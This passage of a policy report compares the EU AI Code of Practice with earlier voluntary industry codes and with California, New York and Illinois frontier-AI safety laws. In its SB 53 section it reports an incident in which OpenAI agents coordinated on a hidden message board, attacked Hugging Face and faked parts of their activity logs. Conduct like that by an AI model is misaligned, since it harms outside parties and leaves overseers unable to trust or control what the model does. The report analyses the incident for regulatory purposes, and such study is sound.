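The Code cannot trigger that second presumption, because it is not mandatory. The patient would instead have to argue that Article 55 of the AI Act, which is mandatory, is a product safety requirement and that Firm B broke it. A court might then look at the Code to decide what Article 55 requires, just as the AI Office would.

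The Code could also affect the case in two other ways. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the patient could argue that people are entitled to expect what most leading developers have promised to do. Firm B might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product came out, a defence the directive allows in most countries. That defence would be hard to maintain if signatories' outside testers routinely found the same flaw in similar models.

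The Code fits better in an ordinary negligence case, where the question is whether Firm B took reasonable care. German courts, for instance, often treat private technical standards as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of the care they can expect from a competent company. Firm B would reply that the AI Act expressly allows other means of compliance, which is a good answer if it can show that it used them. Signing the Code would not make a company safe from such claims, because a court can find that the whole industry was careless.

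It seems likely that some court will use the Code in this way, but a regulator cannot rely on that. The first judgment is probably years away, and the directive leaves out many victims. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. The hospital could not use it to recover its own losses, nor could Hugging Face in a similar case.

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Voss complains that the EU has neglected the subject since, and other members of the European Parliament have proposed new liability provisions to fill gaps in the AI Act.

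#### Public buyers and business customers

A ministry that buys an AI service can write safety terms into the contract. The EU already offers model clauses for public buyers of AI, but they are voluntary and deal with finished systems more than with the underlying models. A ministry that accepted only suppliers that had signed the Code would risk breaking EU procurement law, which generally requires buyers to accept equivalent proof. It could instead ask every bidder for the results of outside safety tests, whether or not the developer had signed.

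Such terms would influence companies that depend on large contracts, but most of those, such as Microsoft and Mistral, have signed the code anyway. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, so losing a few public contracts would hardly affect its income.

Private customers can also ask for test results, a warning when the model changes, or compensation if the model causes harm. From December 2027 the AI Act will give some of them a legal right to part of this. A company that builds a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, will need a written agreement in which the model's supplier promises the information and technical access the company needs to comply. This requirement also covers open-weight models.

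The right covers what the customer needs for its own product, which is much less than the Code asks for. A recruitment company, for example, does not need a study of pathogens. The customers best placed to demand more are banks, insurers and cloud companies that buy on a large scale and can switch suppliers. A start-up that downloads open weights usually gets only a standard licence, which disclaims all warranties.

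## How well have earlier voluntary codes worked?

Customers and courts can put only limited pressure on a firm that refuses to sign the Code, so it matters a good deal whether signing a code changes what a firm does. Governments and trade associations have been signing firms up to voluntary codes for decades, and researchers have studied the effects of several. The results are mostly disappointing, with one exception concerning accidents at chemical plants.

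### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The promises included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and protecting the models' weights from theft. No statute required the companies to keep these promises, and nobody had the job of checking whether they did.

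*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers each one for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Three of the questions cover red-teaming: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover every risk listed in the commitments, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got all three points, while Meta got two.

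The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta each got 67 percent, and Apple came last with 13. The promises differed even more than the companies did:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
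| Share information with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for the last promise because Palantir gets full marks in the results table and zero in the text. In both versions, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

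The top score overstates the industry's performance, because companies that make no audio or image models got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent. All 16 companies also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

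A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, though it may still have done so. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security may prefer not to describe it. Vague wording also made the promises harder to score. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76 percent of them. It is hard to say, for example, what would count as keeping a promise to protect children. Meta got that point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides abuse material from detection.

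The study also has no scores for the same companies before July 2023, or for companies that never signed, so it cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the promises better.

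### Seoul, where a promise was easy to check

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, are closer to the EU Code's safety chapter. Sixteen companies signed at first. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty in total. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

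The plainest promise in the document was to publish a framework, and anyone can check whether a company has done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published one as of March 2025. In November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories still had not, including all three Chinese ones (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. No regulator had the power to act against those eight.

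Mistral signed in Seoul but is missing from METR's list. It has since signed the EU Code, so it must now give the AI Office a framework for any model that carries systemic risk. The AI Office can request that framework, whereas no regulator could request the one promised in Seoul.

The frameworks that do exist score poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

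The researchers scored what the companies wrote and did not check what they do. The scores also don't measure whether the companies kept the Seoul promises, which ask for much less than a nuclear regulator would. But a company that copied each competitor's best practice would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so the field's newness cannot fully explain the low scores.

The study does bear directly on one Seoul commitment. The signatories had promised to set risk thresholds, yet all twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Many wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause in development, a promise that nobody outside the company can show it has broken.

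The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, also rated the companies on their Seoul promises and concluded that they had fallen short. But it credited many of them with addressing the serious risks, including biological weapons and deceptive models, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

Each company writes its own framework, so it can also weaken that framework. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment without a log of changes.

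*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several ways of governing AI, rates the AI companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest in design and as failing on four of six dimensions. It argues that when one company lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. OpenAI's framework includes a clause that lets it lower its standards if a rival ships first, as The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) notes. OpenAI added the clause in 2025 with conditions, including that it would publicly announce any such change.

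*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic downgraded its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. In July, a third-party review found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols (Iowa Public Radio, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026).

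There is also some evidence that firms keep voluntary commitments even when doing so is expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run after researchers rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's own framework. Voss reports that some business customers lost access in the middle of a task, without warning. However, the pause is not a clean test of a voluntary commitment, because OpenAI had also signed the EU Code and the Commission had just gained the power to fine it.

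Governments still ask for more promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pledge at the White House that covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses President Trump's name for it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December, several developers accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" after a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

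Meta signed the White House pledge even though it had refused the EU Code. It had also signed the 2023 promises and the Seoul commitments. Meta evidently does not object to voluntary safety promises in general, or even to a promise about independent audits. One difference is that the EU Code comes with a regulator.

### The disinformation code, and the company that left it

The EU's code against online disinformation is the nearest precedent for the AI Code because it began without a dedicated law to support it and later gained one. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first version in 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. They agreed to make political advertising more transparent, act against fake accounts and cut off advertising money to sites that spread falsehoods.

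The companies reported on their own progress. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that the companies applied it unevenly and that the code lacked common definitions and indicators, which made platforms hard to compare.

The 2022 version was far more detailed, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Signatories had to report figures, often for each country. Thirty-four organisations signed, including Twitter, but each could choose which commitments to accept.

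Elon Musk had bought Twitter by the end of that year, and in May 2023 he withdrew it from the code. Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible, answered that the company still had obligations, referring to the Digital Services Act. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025) notes that the Commission had designated Twitter as a very large platform in April 2023, which brought it under the strictest duties in that law.

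A pilot study of six platforms in Spain, Poland and Slovakia, published that September, found that X, formerly Twitter, had the largest share of disinformation. Musk had dismissed many of the company's moderators months before it left the code, so the exit and the high share of disinformation probably have the same cause, rather than the exit causing the disinformation.

Other companies stayed but dropped parts of the code. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checking to its search results or YouTube, and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, found that the largest platforms together had signed up to nearly a third fewer measures than in 2022.

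In February 2025 the Commission approved converting the code into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective 1 July. The code remained voluntary, but since July the independent audit that large platforms must pay for every year has also covered their promises under it.

The companies dropped promises a few months before auditors would begin to check them, and the coming audits may be the reason. But politics may have mattered as much, since Trump had just returned to office and Meta had just announced the end of fact-checking in the United States. The AI Code at least limits this kind of retreat, because a company can refuse a whole chapter but not single measures within it.

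#### Did the fine on X rest on the code?

The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, seven months after X left the code, and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). AP's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reported that this was the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act.

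The Commission gave three reasons for fining X, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). X sold a blue checkmark that misled users and exposed them to scams by impersonators. Its public archive of advertisements was opaque and unreliable. X also obstructed researchers who wanted data.

All three are breaches of duties in the Digital Services Act. The fine was not based on the code, and could not have been even if X had stayed, because firms cannot be fined for breaking the code. The 2022 code also had commitments on advertising archives and data for researchers. Legislators had put binding versions of both into the statute, so X was still bound by them after it left the code.

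So the EU can penalize a company that leaves a code, at least where the statute is specific. An official can check whether the archive's search function works. The proceedings also covered a vaguer question, whether X was doing enough against the manipulation of information on its platform. This falls under a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which is about as open-ended as Article 55 of the AI Act. The Commission had not yet decided that part of the case when it announced the fine, two years after proceedings began.

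Meta's position is similar to X's. A missing summary of training data would resemble X's broken archive, and weak tests for biological risks would resemble the part of X's case that was still open.

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission one advantage that the AI Act does not. Its recital 104 says that the Commission may consider a platform's refusal to join a code "without proper explanations" when deciding whether the platform has broken the law.

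### Chemical companies that promised to pollute less

Economists know far more about chemical plants than about AI companies. The American chemical industry set up its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and a decade in which the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 to 14 percent. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme, which had six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

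The codes specified what procedures companies had to have, but not what results they had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" but did not say by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never did so over the programme.

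*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with the rest of the industry, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. The comparison was possible because federal law requires every sizeable plant to report its toxic emissions, whether or not its owner is a member.

They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they worked out how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that. A large plant in a dirty sector could therefore be rated clean for its type.

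Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than comparable companies that did not. They were also larger and better known. After joining, they improved no faster than the others, and in some of the calculations they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is no longer statistically significant when each company is compared only with itself over time, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

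Later work on pollution is no more favorable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of reductions.

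#### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66. That is a cut of about 15 percent from the 4.3 or so accidents per 100 plants a year that the first estimate implies would otherwise have happened.

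For the larger estimate, the economists used regulators' pressure on companies over pollution to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. Such pressure makes a company more likely to join, and they assume that it does not affect accidents in any other way. That may be wrong, since a manager who expects pollution inspectors may also repair valves, which could prevent accidents. Even the smaller estimate amounts to about $180 million a year in avoided losses.

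One plausible reason the programme worked for accidents but not for pollution is that an explosion badly damages the company itself, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A company that learns from its competitors how to prevent explosions therefore has a strong reason to use what it learns.

If that is right, the AI Code should work best for measures that also protect the provider. A signatory has its own reasons to guard its model's weights, because their theft would hurt it. It has less reason to run a long study of whether the model helps with biological weapons, because that mainly protects everyone else.

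#### Outside certifiers made no visible difference

Companies in the programme assessed themselves until 2005, when the association began requiring members to hire outside certifiers. The change does not seem to have reduced emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

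The certifiers mostly checked whether a company had the right management system, and a company can have an excellent system on paper even if its pipes leak. The same problem could arise with the parts of the AI Code that deal with frameworks, job descriptions and reports. It is less of a concern for the Code's outside testers, who examine the model itself.

### When self-regulation works

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies do what they promise, using American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation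 can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

The AI Code does not fit these conditions very well. Companies signed it when binding duties were about to begin and fines were a year away, and the AI Office has only a few dozen people to monitor them. The comparison is loose, because factories under an established law differ from AI developers under a new one, but it gives little reason to expect that signing the code can replace inspection.

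Andrew King, who worked on the chemical study, thinks effective programmes need clear, impartial checks, as well as the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners to discipline their members (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business). This seems to contradict the finding about threats, but the two may be compatible if a threat helps to keep existing members in line while also attracting companies that join only to avoid regulation.

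King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with the American nuclear industry, which they treat as a success. The nuclear industry's safety association inspects its members' plants. It twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The association had few members, and regulation limited competition between them.

The safety chapter of the AI Code also covers few companies and has a regulator behind it. But its signatories compete fiercely, and no association of AI developers inspects its members and reports the bad ones.

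### Why a list of signatories proves little

Companies join voluntary codes for different reasons. The economic model of why firms sign predicts that those already doing what a code requires will join first, which fits the White House scores. In the chemical industry, the dirtier companies joined. They had the most to gain from looking like everyone else, and membership gave them some protection if something went wrong, because they could say they had followed accepted practice. A signature on the AI Code could come from either kind of company.

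Comparing signatories with non-signatories can also hide a code's effect. If a code, or the threat of a law behind it, pushes the whole industry to improve, the two groups will look alike. Total emissions from the chemical industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and the companies whose progress sped up after Responsible Care began were the non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it. Meta made its safety framework stricter in April 2026 without signing anything, and the Code may have contributed to that change.

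Unlike the AI Act, none of these cases combined a code with a binding duty on the same subject from the start. No statute backed the White House and Seoul promises, so their poor record is weak evidence of how signatories behave when a regulator can question them. Chemical plants had to obey environmental laws, but they could not use Responsible Care to show that they complied. The disinformation code has been part of the Digital Services Act framework only since July 2025.

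Researchers could judge Responsible Care because they had ten years of public emissions figures, which the law required from members and non-members alike. No equivalent exists for AI models, because only the AI Office sees signatories' full reports.

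## How do governments that chose statutes, or no binding rules, treat developers?

Three American states require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, whether or not the developers sign anything. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its duties on safety plans and audits begin a year later. The three laws share most of their wording. Each developer decides what to promise in its plan and faces a penalty if it doesn't follow the plan.

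### What the states require

California's law, printed in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the 10^26 operations.

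Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework describes the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The law doesn't set the limits or specify the tests.

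The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

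With each new model, the company publishes a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months or so, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they hold much of the expertise, and that it gives public bodies ways to verify their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

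The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts most of this but requires each framework to describe the company's methods "in detail". It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's looser wording and adds a yearly independent audit.

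| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, for systemic risk |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories |
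| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | No; signatories promise outside testing |
| Power in the law to test or withdraw a model | No | No | No | Yes |

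In all three states, a developer must also alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

#### No one can stay out

These laws apply without a developer's signature, so they have no non-signatories. Meta's 2025 revenue was about 400 times the threshold, so training any model with more than 10^26 operations brings it under all three. Meta can offer its safety framework to the AI Office as evidence in Europe, while in California a company in that position can face a penalty for departing from its own framework.

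New York and Illinois go further and forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to a registration than a licence. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it on the grounds that the model is unsafe. Both states also charge developers for the cost of supervising them.

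The penalties are far smaller than the EU's. Meta took in $1 million of revenue in less than three minutes of 2025. A company that fails to file its disclosure statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, which over a year equals about one minute of Meta's revenue. Penalties for several violations would add up, but Meta would have to commit thousands of violations to reach the maximum it faces in Europe.

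The rules are even lighter for smaller developers. A start-up with revenue below $500 million that trains a model above the threshold must publish a basic report, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each of the three laws covers only large developers, so a small one could ignore an incident deadline without risking a penalty under that clause.

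### A weak framework, followed to the letter

The weakness of this design is easiest to see with two firms that have equally capable models, both good at breaking into computer networks.

Firm C says in its framework that it will do testing "appropriate to the risk" and "may consider" an outside review. Four of its engineers test the model for two days, find nothing they consider alarming, and the firm releases it.

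Under its strict framework, Firm D promises that two outside teams will each spend ten working days attacking the safeguards before it releases any model with strong hacking skills. After the first team finishes, a competitor announces a launch, and Firm D releases its model when the second team has had only six days.

Firm D broke the law and Firm C did not, because Firm C did everything it wrote down, although Firm D tested its model far more thoroughly. California's Attorney General only has to compare the ten days Firm D promised with the six the team got, and can then ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million. If Firm D's report for the new model claimed that it had followed its framework, that could be a second violation.

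Firm D could have avoided the problem by cutting the ten days to five before the launch and publishing the change, with a reason, within 30 days. Its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next time.

Vague wording in OpenAI's own framework has already made an alleged breach of SB 53 harder to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had rated companies on their Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with a high cyber risk. OpenAI denied any breach and called the framework's wording ambiguous, Fortune reported. It said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

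Under Article 55, the EU's AI Office could object to Firm C's two days of testing even though Firm C never promised more, but it would have to prove that two days was inadequate. California's Attorney General has a simple case to prove, but only against a company that broke a promise it chose to make.

#### What might catch Firm C

The state laws do put some pressure on a firm like C. It has to publish its framework, so journalists, customers and competitors can see how little it promises. It cannot make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it can't advertise its two days of testing as rigorous. This pressure works only if someone reads the framework and cares what it says.

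The best legal argument against Firm C is under New York law. "Testing appropriate to the risk" hardly describes a method "in detail", and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that fails to publish a compliant document. The new office could also use its rulemaking power to define "in detail", for example by requiring each framework to state who does the testing and for how long. The office still could not decide how much testing is enough, but a company that has to state that four employees test for two days may well decide to do more.

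Illinois's audit would be more useful against Firm D than against Firm C. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws, and for Firm D it would be. An auditor with access to unredacted documents would notice Firm D's missing four days and have to report a material deviation. For Firm C, the auditor would compare two days of testing with a promise of appropriate testing and probably find nothing wrong. The audit has to cover compliance with the law's framework and reporting duties, but it does not have to assess the quality of the framework itself.

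To protect the auditor's independence, the law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer publishes the report with redactions, and even the Attorney General has a right only to a redacted copy. The chemical industry's experience with outside certifiers is not encouraging either.

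### SB 53's first test

The first test of SB 53 was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 AI agents found a hidden message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their activity logs. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

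His conclusion follows from how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe of the size described above. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, which resembles what the agents did. But it applies only outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so one can reasonably argue that the exception for tests does not apply. The catastrophe condition is harder to meet, since nobody was hurt.

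Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators deliberately narrowed SB 53's duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. A developer whose model weights are stolen therefore has to report the theft under SB 53 only if somebody is injured or killed, or a catastrophe follows. A signatory to the EU Code must report such a theft within five days.

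The shorter 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped. Both states copied California's definition, so developers there would not have to report such an incident either.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. He could bring a case even without a reportable incident, because a company also breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework. That framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The strength of any case therefore depends a good deal on what OpenAI chose to promise in its framework.

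There seems to be no thorough study yet of whether developers comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), pointing out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions.

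California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, though other laws may protect their colleagues. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual incident report from 2027, but it will combine the figures and leave out the companies' names.

#### Statutes get watered down too

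Critics of the EU Code complained that companies won concessions while experts were drafting it. The state laws were similarly weakened before they were final. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to CSIS, legislators added an outside audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. The first version of the RAISE Act also required audits, but the requirement was dropped after fierce opposition.

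New York's penalties shrank as well. The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law allows a tenth of those amounts. CSIS concludes that the most ambitious state bills failed, while the ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local he believes the bill would have covered the OpenAI hack. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna argued that AI safety is better regulated at the federal level.

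California legislators proposed further AI bills in December 2026. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports a proposal to station independent auditors in the companies that build the most advanced models. In *RTFB*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) closely reads two of the new bills and endorses both. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, and he expects it to pass in similar form. The more aggressive SB 27 would limit the computing power companies may use for AI research and could let the government restrict how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier.

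### The fight over a federal law

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the Trump administration has tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their federal funds. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act anyway. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one.

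The administration became more worried about safety in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered a government review of such models before release. Its June order only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access. A federal testing centre has such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but CSIS does not list Meta among them.

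The same month, the government used its export control powers to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This restriction was harsher than any that the three state laws allow, and the powers used to impose it come with no framework or audit.

#### What Congress might do

The federal proposal that would most directly affect the state laws is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. It would set national rules and, for three years after it passed, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.

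If Congress passed the draft in its current form, large parts of the three state laws would probably stop applying. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The loss of protection would depend on the national rules that replaced the state laws. A federal copy of SB 53 would cover companies nationwide, but the same problem would arise with Firm C.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override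 some state laws, a provision that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

The advocates have a good point that requiring a judge's approval protects companies against a hasty or politically motivated ban, which is a reasonable worry after the export order. But by the time officials can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, people may already have downloaded or used the model. The European Commission can restrict a model by its own decision, which the company can then challenge in court.

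The main argument for overriding state laws is that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Lawyers disagree about how serious this problem is. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's as yet another unique standard. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have in effect created a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's view seems closer to the truth for now, because a developer can largely satisfy all three laws by describing its framework in detail, reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. If California passes SB 27, the patchwork argument will become much stronger.

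The state laws also allow for a federal standard. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can designate federal rules, or even a guidance document, as sufficient for incident reporting. A company may then follow the designated document instead of the state's rules, much as a provider in Europe can choose to follow the Code. A company that makes this choice and then fails to comply has broken state law, whereas a signatory that breaks the Code has not necessarily broken any law. Illinois would allow the same substitution for its whole act, provided that the federal rules include equivalent audits.

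### South Korea, Japan, China and the UK

Governments outside the EU and the United States vary widely in how much they compel developers. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents, including ones from China, Japan and South Korea. It finds that the rules describe the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give companies too little guidance on how to carry one out. The EU Code is supposed to fill roughly that gap.

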